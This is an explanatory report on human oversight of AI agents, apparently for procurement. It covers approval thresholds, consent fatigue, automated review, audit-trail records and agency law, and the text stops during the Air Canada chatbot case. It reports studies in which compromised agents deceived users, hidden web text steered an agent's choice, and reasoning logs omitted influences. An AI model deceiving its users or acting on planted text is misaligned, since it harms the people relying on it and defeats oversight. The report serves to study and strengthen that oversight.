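The manufacturer could require a person to approve every action before the agents take it, or only actions above a threshold. It could also check actions afterwards, or watch the agents work and step in when necessary.

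| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A short trial of a new agent | Reviewers stop reading |
| Approve above a threshold | Large, irreversible or unusual actions | Errors below the threshold pass |
| Sample afterwards | Cheap, reversible actions in large numbers | Too late to prevent anything |
| Monitor with power to stop | Long tasks that go wrong gradually | Fast actions finish before a person reacts |

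Random sampling is better at catching repeated mistakes than one-off ones. If agents make the same mistake in six of their 300 daily actions, an auditor who checks 30 at random has a 47% chance of catching at least one. If the auditor repeats this daily, the chance rises to 96% over five days. A mistake that happens only once has a 10% chance of being caught. Sampling therefore suits quote requests, but not emails containing confidential drawings.

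Monitoring works only if there is time to stop the action. A person can interrupt an agent that is spending an hour comparing suppliers, but PA-7 can place an order in a second. The manufacturer can create the time, for example by having suppliers hold goods until noon, or it can let a program do the monitoring. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex can send actions that cross the edge of its sandbox to a separate agent, which approves or denies them in place of the user. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that tracks where data came from and blocks suspicious actions. With one model, it cut the number of malicious test runs that did harm from 52 of 120 to 6. It also reduced the number of harmless runs the agent finished from 104 of 120 to 100.

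These methods work better together than alone. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT agent asks the user to confirm high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. The manufacturer could run an automated check on all 300 actions, require approval for any that are large, irreversible or unfamiliar, and review a sample of the rest.

### How often users approve, skip and interrupt

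The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if the other 3% were bad. Anthropic says most prompts probably concern routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but plans may also need changes more often than single commands do.

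Experienced users approve actions less often and interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving to monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. The figures are consistent with that account, but they don't show how many errors users caught or missed.

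*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of damage involving agents and users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt didn't explain what the command would do in 31 (some reports fall in both groups). The collection doesn't include all the times a prompt prevented damage, so it can't show how often review fails.

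### Experiments on people reviewing agents

Experiments can measure how often people refuse bad requests, which usage data can't, because the researchers know which requests are bad. In the largest experiment, which Anthropic published in August, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

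The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers who are. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result and used that result to justify making automated review the default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that people stop paying attention to constant prompts, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going too far. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

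Reviewers did much better in other experiments. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, on subjects including procurement. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

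| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with assembled history | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The difference may be largely due to how common bad requests were. Someone who has just clicked through 50 harmless orders will probably read the next one less carefully than someone who has just seen two suspicious ones. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell the cause from the table. But if about one in a hundred of PA-7's orders is wrong, the managers' situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

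The higher rates have other weaknesses. Some of Yan's bad requests were arguably welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Hossain and colleagues had only 20 people per interface. They also compared the assembled history with a plain log of the same facts, and couldn't rule out that the two worked equally well. Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the facts in either form. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each.

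In Yan's study, fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. A second group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that came back to them. In a third group, a model screened the actions first and sent every unwanted one to the user, but users still approved 46% of them. The sessions took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to matter, and Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Still, a threshold gives the manager time to think but doesn't ensure that the manager uses it.

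Better displays don't reliably fix this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people working with the agent got the savings from an aquarium's annual passes wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers then designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Hijacked agents are even harder to catch. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent deceived them.

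Some evidence about prompts at important moments is encouraging. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as misleading default settings. They avoided ten of the 16 designs more often than people browsing alone, four equally often and two less often. They almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked, for example before placing an order. But they tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and several never saw the alternatives.

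### Older research on warnings and automation

Hossain and colleagues summarize several findings on similar problems that researchers studied long before people used AI agents. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few phone users looked at the permissions an app requested at installation, and few understood them. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept a consent dialog more readily when it looks like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings is more encouraging because it showed that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

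Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Research on it, which Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in 2010, suggests that a manager who has seen PA-7 get 200 orders right will look less closely at the next one, even if there are few prompts.

NIST drew on this kind of experience in its August 2026 post, which warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue. The post compares this to attackers who send someone login prompts until the person approves one just to stop the prompts. An agent that asks too often can similarly train its user to click "allow", and those approvals no longer show that anybody made a decision. One remedy NIST mentions is an approved "flight plan", much like the manager's advance approval of the conveyor overhaul.

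The NIST post bases its warning on experience with logins and contains no new measurements of agents. The direct evidence on agents shows that coders approve nearly everything, and that paid testers miss most dangerous commands and refuse less often as prompts accumulate. None of these studies tested managers approving a few large purchases with company money. We can only infer that such managers would do better, mainly from how people behaved when they supervised an agent on manipulative websites.

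### A rule for when to ask

The manufacturer can compare what a review saves with what it costs. Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the errors that the reviewer misses remain, so the expected loss is p × L × (1 − d). The review saves the difference, and asking is worthwhile if:

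p × L × d > c

PA-7 may currently place a €1,800 order without approval. Suppose 1% of such orders are wrong, a wrong order wastes the whole €1,800, and a review costs €3 (three minutes at €60 an hour). If the manager catches 60% of errors, a review saves an average of 0.01 × €1,800 × 0.6 = €10.80, so the manufacturer should require approval. If habit has cut the catch rate to 10%, a review saves only €1.80, less than it costs. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, it would save €2.45, which is still less than €3.

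With the same figures, asking for approval saves money when L is greater than c ÷ (p × d), which is €500 if d is 0.6 and €3,000 if d is 0.1. The right limit therefore depends on how attentive the managers are, which may itself depend on the limit. If the manufacturer lowers the limit to €500 to catch more errors, managers get prompts for many more orders. If d then falls to 0.1, reviewing most of those orders costs more than it saves, and managers also miss more errors in the large ones.

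Each prompt reduces the attention managers give to later ones, an effect that is easy to overlook when considering one prompt at a time. A 20-second glance costs about 33 cents, so on its own it seems worthwhile even at d = 0.1, where it saves €1.80. The manufacturer can measure d by occasionally showing managers a test order that contains a deliberate mistake and that the gateway would never send. Ten test orders would usually be enough to tell a d of 0.6 from one of 0.1.

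In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a related model, which sets checkpoints by comparing the time a user spends checking an agent with the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the work. In a simulated environment, 48 people tried the model's checkpoints and, separately, a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut average task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the model assumes that a check always reveals an error and that the agent can redo the work, and either assumption may not hold for a purchase.

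### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also refuse correct orders. Suppose a manager wrongly refuses 2% of them, and each refusal delays a repair at a cost of €100. That costs 0.99 × 0.02 × €100 = €1.98 per review, and asking is still worthwhile at d = 0.6. If the manager refuses 10%, the cost is €9.90, which leaves only €0.90 of the €10.80, less than the review's €3 cost. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests, though half the requests they saw were malicious, so they had reason to be suspicious.

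The formula also omits deterrence. A supplier that knows a person reads its large invoices may not try to overcharge. The company's records will then show very few errors, and a manager who puts that low p into the formula will conclude that the reviews are unnecessary, even though the supplier could start overcharging once they stop.

Some people are entitled to a human decision regardless of the time or expense. If an agent handles staff records and proposes to stop someone's sick pay, the employee is entitled to have a person consider the case, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. The rule doesn't account for this entitlement, or for laws that may require human oversight of some decisions.

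The formula works poorly for rare catastrophes because nobody can estimate their probability well. Suppose a wrong part in a safety system could cause a €50 million accident. If d is 0.1 and the chance of the accident is one in a million, asking is worth €5 and the manufacturer should ask. At one in ten million, asking is worth 50 cents and it shouldn't. No purchasing record is long enough to show which probability is right. The formula also treats a loss that would bankrupt the company as a larger version of a small one.

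### Whether some approvals should be mandatory

These omissions are the main argument for always requiring approval for certain classes of action, regardless of the calculated result. The company that estimates p and L usually wants the agent to run without interruptions, and it may not bear the whole loss. A fixed rule gives the company less room to choose estimates that suit it, and is easier for an outsider to check. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* argues that actions such as disclosing personal data or accepting legal terms should stay under human control because they involve value judgments. Anthropic, which has made automated review its default, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

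The first argument against mandatory approval is that a tired reviewer adds little. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers refused only six of those. Requiring both the check and human approval would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Mandatory approval can also make things worse if the company treats it as a substitute for limits and automated checks. And lists of mandatory approvals tend to grow, because every accident is a reason to add a class of actions and nobody wants to be the person who removed one. If the list gets long enough, reviewers will again face the 300 prompts a day.

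Mandatory approval seems justified for a short list of actions, on top of automated checks. For the manufacturer's agents, the list could cover accepting contract terms, changing a supplier's bank details, and buying parts for safety systems. If adding a class of actions would push managers past a set number of approval prompts a day, the head of procurement should have to remove or narrow another class first. The requirement should cover only actions that create a risk, not those that reduce one. An agent that notices an overheating motor shouldn't have to wait for a manager before switching it off.

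## Keeping records that show who authorized what

An approval is little help in a later dispute unless somebody can show that it happened. Suppose that in May 2027 an auditor at the manufacturer questions a €7,500 invoice from Supplier B for 30 bearings that PA-7 ordered on 9 March. The buyer has left the company, and the plant manager doesn't remember the order. The auditor wants to know:

- Did the buyer ask for these bearings?
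- Did PA-7's mandate allow the order?
- Who approved it?
- Which agent placed it?

Supplier B's ordinary log has one relevant line:

```
2027-03-09 10:35  order 88213 executed  EUR 7500.00  account buyer-3
```

This shows that Supplier B's system processed an order through the buyer's account, but not who was using the account. It also contains no request, limit or approval. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a similar example, a log entry that reads "payment executed". It notes that rules such as SOX (a US law on corporate financial reporting) and PSD2 (the EU's payment services directive) require companies to be able to show who made a transaction and who authorized it.

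The manufacturer may have the missing facts in other systems, with the buyer's request in a chat history, the mandate in the policy system and the approval on the authorization server. But if each system uses its own reference numbers, the auditor has to match entries by time and amount. If PA-7 placed two €7,500 orders that morning and a manager approved only one, the auditor could easily match the approval to the wrong order.

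### How the proposed architecture works

Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is an Internet-Draft, last revised on 7 September 2026. It is meant for reconstructing events afterwards, and leaves controlling agents in real time out of scope. For PA-7's purchase, it would work roughly like this:

1. The procurement app records what the buyer asked for, and any later approvals or refusals.
2. PA-7's side records what the agent did and any authority it passed to other agents.
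3. Supplier B records each request as it arrived, not as PA-7 described it.
4. All of them include a shared context in their messages and records. It contains an ID for the whole task, the ID of the event that led to this one, the party acting and the party it acts for. The context can travel in a message header or inside an access token.
5. An auditing service puts the records into a common format and signs them. It can also add evidence of where they came from, or register them in a public or shared log.
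6. The auditor retrieves all the records with the same task ID and follows the references from one event to the next.

Because each party records its own part, the auditor can compare the records. If PA-7's record lists 30 bearings and Supplier B's lists 300, at least one is wrong. With a single log, the auditor would see only one number and have no reason to doubt it.

The references between events also help when clocks are out of sync. If the manager approves the order at 10:34 and Supplier B accepts it at 10:35, but Supplier B's clock is two minutes slow, the order is logged at 10:33 and appears to come before the approval. A reference from the order to the approval shows the correct sequence.

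The draft has roles for the user, the agent and the service, but none for the owner. To find the head of procurement, the auditor has to look up PA-7 in the manufacturer's register. A purchasing standard could require each record to include the register entry number.

### Four types of record

| Type | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | The buyer asks PA-7 for 30 bearings |
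| Action | An operation at the point where it takes effect | Supplier B accepts the order |
| Delegation | Authority passing from one party to another, with its limits | PA-7 lets a sub-agent request quotes |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | A manager approves an order above €2,000 |

The last type is useful because an agent's authority can change while it works. One of Kühlewind and Birkholz's use cases is a procurement agent that manages orders and stock for days or weeks. An auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any given minute by going through the changes in order.

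The draft's sample records for a calendar agent, which all share one task ID, accidentally illustrate the point. At 10:00, the agent creates a calendar event, which requires write access. At 10:01, it gives a sub-agent permission to send email. At 10:02, the user approves write access, and the record lists only read access before that change. If these were real records, the agent would have used a permission two minutes before getting it and passed on an email permission that no record shows it had. The samples are only meant to illustrate the format, but an auditor who found a trail like this would want the operator to explain it.

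The draft is less clear about who makes an action record. In one place it says the agent makes these records and services make a separate kind, called service records. Elsewhere it says an action record comes from the boundary where the action took effect, and its list of record types omits service records. An accountability standard should call for records from both the agent and the service, because PA-7's account of what it ordered isn't evidence of what Supplier B received.

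### The wrong plane ticket

In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but can't tell which of the three agents is at fault.

With linked records, an auditor could compare the instructions at each step and look for the first one that doesn't match the step before:

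- If the user's agent asked the agency for "the earliest flight, any class", the error began with the user's own agent.
- If it asked for the cheapest economy fare and the agency's agent left out "economy", the error began at the agency.
- If the airline's agent received a request for economy and booked business class anyway, the error began at the airline.

This requires records from both the sender and the recipient of each message. Otherwise the agency could claim that the word "economy" never arrived, and the auditor would have only the sender's record to check that claim against.

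The records may also show that every agent passed the request on accurately. Perhaps the airline's agent found a business-class ticket reduced from €2,400 to €900 and treated it as cheap. The auditor can then see where the misunderstanding happened, but must still judge whether that reading of "cheap" was reasonable.

### Attestation and transparency logs

A dishonest party could forge a record, or deny later that it made one. The architecture has an optional defense against each.

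Attestation helps an auditor judge whether a record is authentic. In its simplest form, the party that made the record signs it. Remote attestation adds evidence of what software was running, and how it was configured, when it made the record, and a separate verifier checks that evidence. For example, the manufacturer's gateway could provide evidence that it was running unmodified software with version 14 of the procurement rules. If no such evidence is available, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording its absence, which may interest an auditor.

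A transparency log is a list that parties can add records to but can't edit. The auditing service submits a signed record, and the log returns a receipt that ties the record to a position in the list. If the vendor that runs PA-7 changes "30 bearings" to "3 bearings" in May, the altered record no longer matches the March receipt. Every auditor with access to the log sees the same history, so the vendor can't show different versions to the manufacturer and Supplier B.

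Neither method guarantees that a record is true. If PA-7's software wrongly records that the buyer asked for the bearings, attestation can show which software made the false entry, and the receipt can show that the entry existed on 9 March. A log also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to keep records or operators in every role conspiring. They also don't rely on a single verifier or log, because an attacker could compromise either. A company that needs more protection can use several and check that they agree.

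The manufacturer probably doesn't need all this for every quote request. It could register approvals and orders above €2,000 in an outside log and keep the rest in its own database. The extra protection is most useful for records that somebody would gain by changing.

### Why an agent's own log is not enough

Suppose the buyer insists they asked for 3 bearings, not 30. The vendor produces PA-7's log, which contains a request for 30. But the vendor controls the log and may owe the manufacturer money if the buyer is right.

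Signing the log with PA-7's key doesn't prove the log is unaltered if the vendor can use that key to sign a new version. In some logs, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the sequence. But a vendor that controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore conclude that an agent's records of its own actions can provide useful technical data but can't give a third party non-repudiation.

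The procurement app's record of the request would be better evidence, as long as the manufacturer runs the app and PA-7 can't write to its records. If that record also contains "30", the buyer probably did ask for 30, because the manufacturer had no reason to invent a number that hurts its own case. Supplier B's record is less useful because it can show only what PA-7 ordered.

The draft also allows a cheaper arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the other agent's store. Kühlewind and Birkholz caution that this requires more trust in the companies operating the agents than an independent store would. But the other side has a copy, so the vendor couldn't secretly rewrite a record that Supplier B had already received.

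### The trail of one purchase

The records for the bearings could look like this, with all times in the manufacturer's time zone:

| Time | Type | Recorded by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, 00:00 | Authorization transition | Policy system | Mandate PA-7/2027-Q1 from the head of procurement takes effect |
| 9 March, 09:41 | Interaction | Procurement app | Buyer 3 asks PA-7 for 30 bearings for repair job M-3307 |
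| 09:43 | Delegation | Authorization server | PA-7 lets the price-comparison agent request quotes until 10:30 |
| 10:00 | Action | Supplier B | Supplier B refuses PA-7's €7,500 order and issues a challenge |
| 10:02 | Ledger entry | Gateway | PA-7 has spent €6,200 this month; the gateway reserves €7,500 |
| 10:34 | Authorization transition | Authorization server | The plant manager approves order 88213 |
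| 10:35 | Action | Supplier B | Supplier B accepts order 88213 from PA-7 |

The auditor can now answer all four questions. The buyer asked for the bearings at 09:41. The mandate allowed the order with a manager's approval, and the month's spending of €13,700 was within the monthly limit. The plant manager approved the order, and PA-7 placed it.

Two of these entries go beyond the draft's examples. The ledger entry isn't one of the four types, and the sample records describe authority only by its scope and expiry, which wouldn't show whether an order broke a monthly limit. The mandate also has a different task ID because it took effect long before this task began, so the order's records have to include the mandate's number for the auditor to know which limits applied.

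The approval record could contain:

```json
{
  "event_id": "auth-031",
  "trace_id": "task-7740",
  "parent_id": "supplier-b-204",
  "timestamp": "2027-03-09T10:34:10+01:00",
  "type": "authorization_transition",
  "previous_state": { "place_order": "up to EUR 2000" },
  "new_state": {
    "place_order": "up to EUR 2000",
    "single_order": "order-88213, EUR 7500"
  },
  "trigger": { "type": "manager_approval" },
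  "actor": { "type": "user", "id": "plant-manager-2" },
  "mandate": "PA-7/2027-Q1",
  "screen_hash": "9f2c..."
}
```

The "trace_id" is the task ID, and the "parent_id" refers to Supplier B's refusal at 10:00. The last two fields add to the draft's format. The screen hash lets the auditor check a stored copy of what the manager saw, including the price.

Without this record, the auditor can't tell who approved the purchase. Supplier B's record still shows that PA-7 presented a valid token from the manufacturer's server, so somebody probably approved the order, but the token doesn't have to name the approver. If a faulty setting had let the buyer approve the order, the remaining records would look the same.

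The auditor would at least know that something was missing, because the 10:35 record refers to an event that is no longer in the trail. No later record refers to the last one in a trail, so someone could remove it without leaving such a gap. Both companies therefore have a good reason to record the final order.

If the record of the buyer's request were lost, the order would still have a valid mandate and a named approver, but the remaining records wouldn't show whether the buyer had asked for the purchase. PA-7 might have started it because it misread an email or followed an attacker's instructions on a website.

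### What the records can't show about reasons

Even a complete trail may not explain why PA-7 chose Supplier B when Supplier C offered the same bearings for €300 less. The draft's proposed interaction records could include the model's reasoning, where the model exposes it. But the model generates this text before acting, and the text can omit something that influenced the choice. For example, PA-7's reasoning might mention only Supplier B's faster delivery, even though hidden text on Supplier B's website also influenced the decision.

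A copy of the page that PA-7 read would be better evidence, because an investigator could find the hidden text in it. If the operator still had the same model, settings and inputs, the investigator could also rerun the decision with and without that text. If PA-7 chose Supplier B in 19 of 20 runs with the text and 4 of 20 without it, the text would clearly affect PA-7's choices, although the test couldn't prove that it caused the original one. The test becomes impossible once the vendor retires the model, so the vendor would have to keep old versions for as long as their decisions can be disputed.

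### Retention, access and confidential data

Keeping more records makes it easier to settle disputes, but those records also describe what people wanted, what companies paid and whom they dealt with. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave retention rules to later guidance. Their proposed working group charter, which Birkholz sent to other IETF participants in May (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026), rules out defining auditing policies or compliance frameworks. So even if the IETF finishes the work, someone else will have to decide which records a company must keep and for how long.

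It could be reasonable to keep some records longer than others. The manufacturer might keep orders, approvals and mandates until the warranty has ended and the deadline for claims has passed, but delete full conversations with PA-7 after six months. It should suspend deletion as soon as a dispute begins, so that the party at fault can't delay its answer until the evidence is gone.

Access to the records needs limits too, because they show how the buyer works as well as what PA-7 did. A manager could use them to track how often each buyer changes an instruction or how long each takes to respond. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an optional interface that auditors could use to search by agent, principal or time range, with privacy controls. For most disputes, searching by order number would be enough. The manufacturer could require a second person's approval before anyone searches by employee,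 and keep a record of every search.

#### Trade secrets

Prices and quotes shouldn't appear in a log that other companies can read. The draft's remedy is to register only a hash and keep the content elsewhere. But a hash doesn't hide content that others can guess. There are only a million possible prices up to €10,000, counted in cents, so a competitor who knew everything else in the record could try them all in seconds on an ordinary laptop. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

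Even a hash reveals that something happened at a particular time. The shared context can reveal more, including which agents took part earlier and how large the task is. If Supplier B saw a price-comparison agent in the chain, it would know that it had competitors. The manufacturer could instead send Supplier B a single meaningless ID and keep the list of agents in its own records. Supplier B would then need the manufacturer's help to trace an order further back, so their contract should require that help in a dispute.

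#### Personal data

Records can protect a user's privacy as well as endanger it. In another of Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples, an assistant sends a user's address to a delivery company. Without a record, the user can't easily check who received the address. But a record that includes the address creates another copy that could be stolen. Recording a hash of the message instead avoids the extra copy and still lets the user check the hash against the original message.

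A task ID that stays the same at every service carries the same tracking risk as a permanent agent identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the task ID so that only particular auditors can read it or, when services don't need to match their records, using a different ID at each one. For consumer agents, separate IDs seem a better default, since most purchases never lead to a dispute.

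### The proposal's standing at the IETF

The architecture is an individual draft that expires on 11 March 2027. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for an IETF "birds of a feather" session, a meeting where participants discuss whether to start new work. The aim was to form a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the request's page, which gives no reason.

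Flanagan confirms that a session took place at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco, held from 14 to 20 November. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter and ten minutes for questions to the participants. It excluded presentations of particular solutions. Flanagan doesn't report an outcome, and no decision on a working group appears to be public yet.

The main objection in May was that the work overlapped with that of existing groups. Thomas Fossati, whose comment Birkholz passed on, saw "quite a lot of overlap" with groups including OAuth, WIMSE, RATS (remote attestation) and SCITT (transparency logs), and called this both good and bad. In the same mailing-list thread, Brooks (2026) asked how agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that the new group would rely on other groups for this, and added a sentence to the charter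 saying that the group wouldn't define new identity methods.

That answers part of the objection. According to the May request, only the data model for records would be entirely new, and the rest would adapt existing standards. Some duplication is still likely, especially in how to record delegation chains. "Audit and compliance" was already one of five categories of agent drafts facing the OAuth group in June, according to the IETF minutes. But the manufacturer's auditor lacks a common way to link a request, an approval and an order, and each of those groups covers only part of it. Having them all use the same task ID matters more than whether a new group or an existing one defines that link.

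Sweeney, an engineer building a delegation product called Cred, pointed out that the proposed charter works well for services that use OAuth. But many online shops recognize a customer only by a session cookie, a small file that keeps the customer logged in. An agent shopping there may have no access token to carry the shared context, and the shop may not know that an agent is involved. Sweeney asked for a form of evidence that doesn't depend on the shop using OAuth. Sweeney has a commercial interest in such a format, but the problem is real. If PA-7 logs in to a small supplier's website with the buyer's password, the manufacturer can record the request and the approval, but the supplier's only record may be "order executed".

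## Working out who answers when an agent exceeds its authority

Even complete records don't settle who has to pay for a bad order. Suppose PA-7 orders €3,500 worth of bearings without a manager's approval. "Accountability" can mean the duty to explain how this happened, to put it right, or to bear the loss, and these duties can fall on different parties.

| Duty | What it involves here | Who is likely to have it |
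|---|---|---|
| Explain | Showing which instruction, setting or fault led to the order | The vendor, which has PA-7's logs, and the head of procurement, who set its permissions |
| Repair | Stopping PA-7, cancelling or returning the order, and fixing the fault | The head of procurement and the vendor |
| Pay | Bearing the cost of the unwanted bearings | The manufacturer or Supplier B at first, and perhaps the vendor later |

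The head of procurement has to explain what happened and repair the damage, and a standard can assign both duties. But being the named owner doesn't normally make an employee pay the company's bills. Who pays depends mainly on contracts and national law. Much of the relevant law is American, so we assume for now that US law governs PA-7's orders.

### Authority in agency law

Agency law covers people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents.

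A human buyer whose employer sets a €2,000 limit has actual authority to place a €1,900 order. This is because actual authority covers what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done.

A €3,500 order exceeds that authority, but the employer may still have to pay if the buyer had apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that the supplier must reasonably believe the buyer has authority, based on something the employer said or did. If the employer had paid for several earlier €3,500 orders without complaint, that could be enough. The buyer's assurances alone would not be enough. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, states in its model jury instruction *Apparent Agency* that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent.

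The employer can also ratify the order by approving it afterwards, so that it counts as if the buyer had acted with actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* requires a conscious decision to approve the act, made with full knowledge of all the relevant events.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

PA-7 isn't a person, so it doesn't fit the legal definition of an agent. Powell, in a study of agency law and autonomous systems, notes that the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that a human agent who acts without authority can be personally liable, but software can't be. Supplier B therefore has one fewer party to sue than if PA-7 were a human agent.

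The vendor that runs PA-7 is a company, so it can be a legal agent even though its software can't. In July 2024, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a federal court in California allowed a claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employer's agent.

Courts could also apply apparent authority to software by analogy. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies it to customer-service chatbots by looking at what the business led customers to believe the bot could do. For PA-7, a court would look at what the manufacturer told Supplier B and which earlier orders it had paid for.

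English law also doesn't treat AI as a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarizes a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose views don't bind courts but may persuade them. The taskforce concludes that a company can be vicariously liable for a person who uses AI negligently but not for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable. Some duties stay with a company however carefully it delegates the work. If PA-7 bought a bearing that was too weak and a worker got hurt, the manufacturer could be liable for failing to provide a safe system of work even if nobody there had been careless.

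### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in every US state except New York, which has its own statute. Section 14 covers purchases like PA-7's. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. Proskauer thinks AI agents arguably meet UETA's definition of an electronic agent. A federal law, E-SIGN, also accepts contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

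Section 14 therefore rules out the argument that there was no contract because nobody at the manufacturer looked at the order, but it doesn't determine whether the manufacturer authorized it. The official comments give the example of a company whose computer was programmed to buy goods within particular parameters, and they attribute the computer's order to the company. An order for €3,500 is outside PA-7's parameters, so the example doesn't quite cover it.

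The comments also say that the intention behind such a contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer sees a difficulty because the developer who programs an AI tool and the customer who uses it may want different things. For instance, a developer could make an agent favor a partner's shop when another offers better value.

It can be hard to establish the intention behind software. In the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform. Quoine reversed the trades, but the Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew. That approach is workable for a program with fixed rules, but *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that it becomes more of a fiction as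 agents do things their operators never considered.

UETA's rule on errors, section 10, protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated site with no confirmation page. If the buyer's own agent makes the mistake, the ordinary law of mistake applies, along with any contract between the parties. The section is therefore less helpful to PA-7's owner than the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests in reading it to let people avoid purchases by shopping agents that gave them no chance to correct an error.

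### Court decisions so far

The best-known decision concerns a chatbot that only gave information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of getting their ticket, even if they had already travelled. This contradicted a page on the airline's website. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

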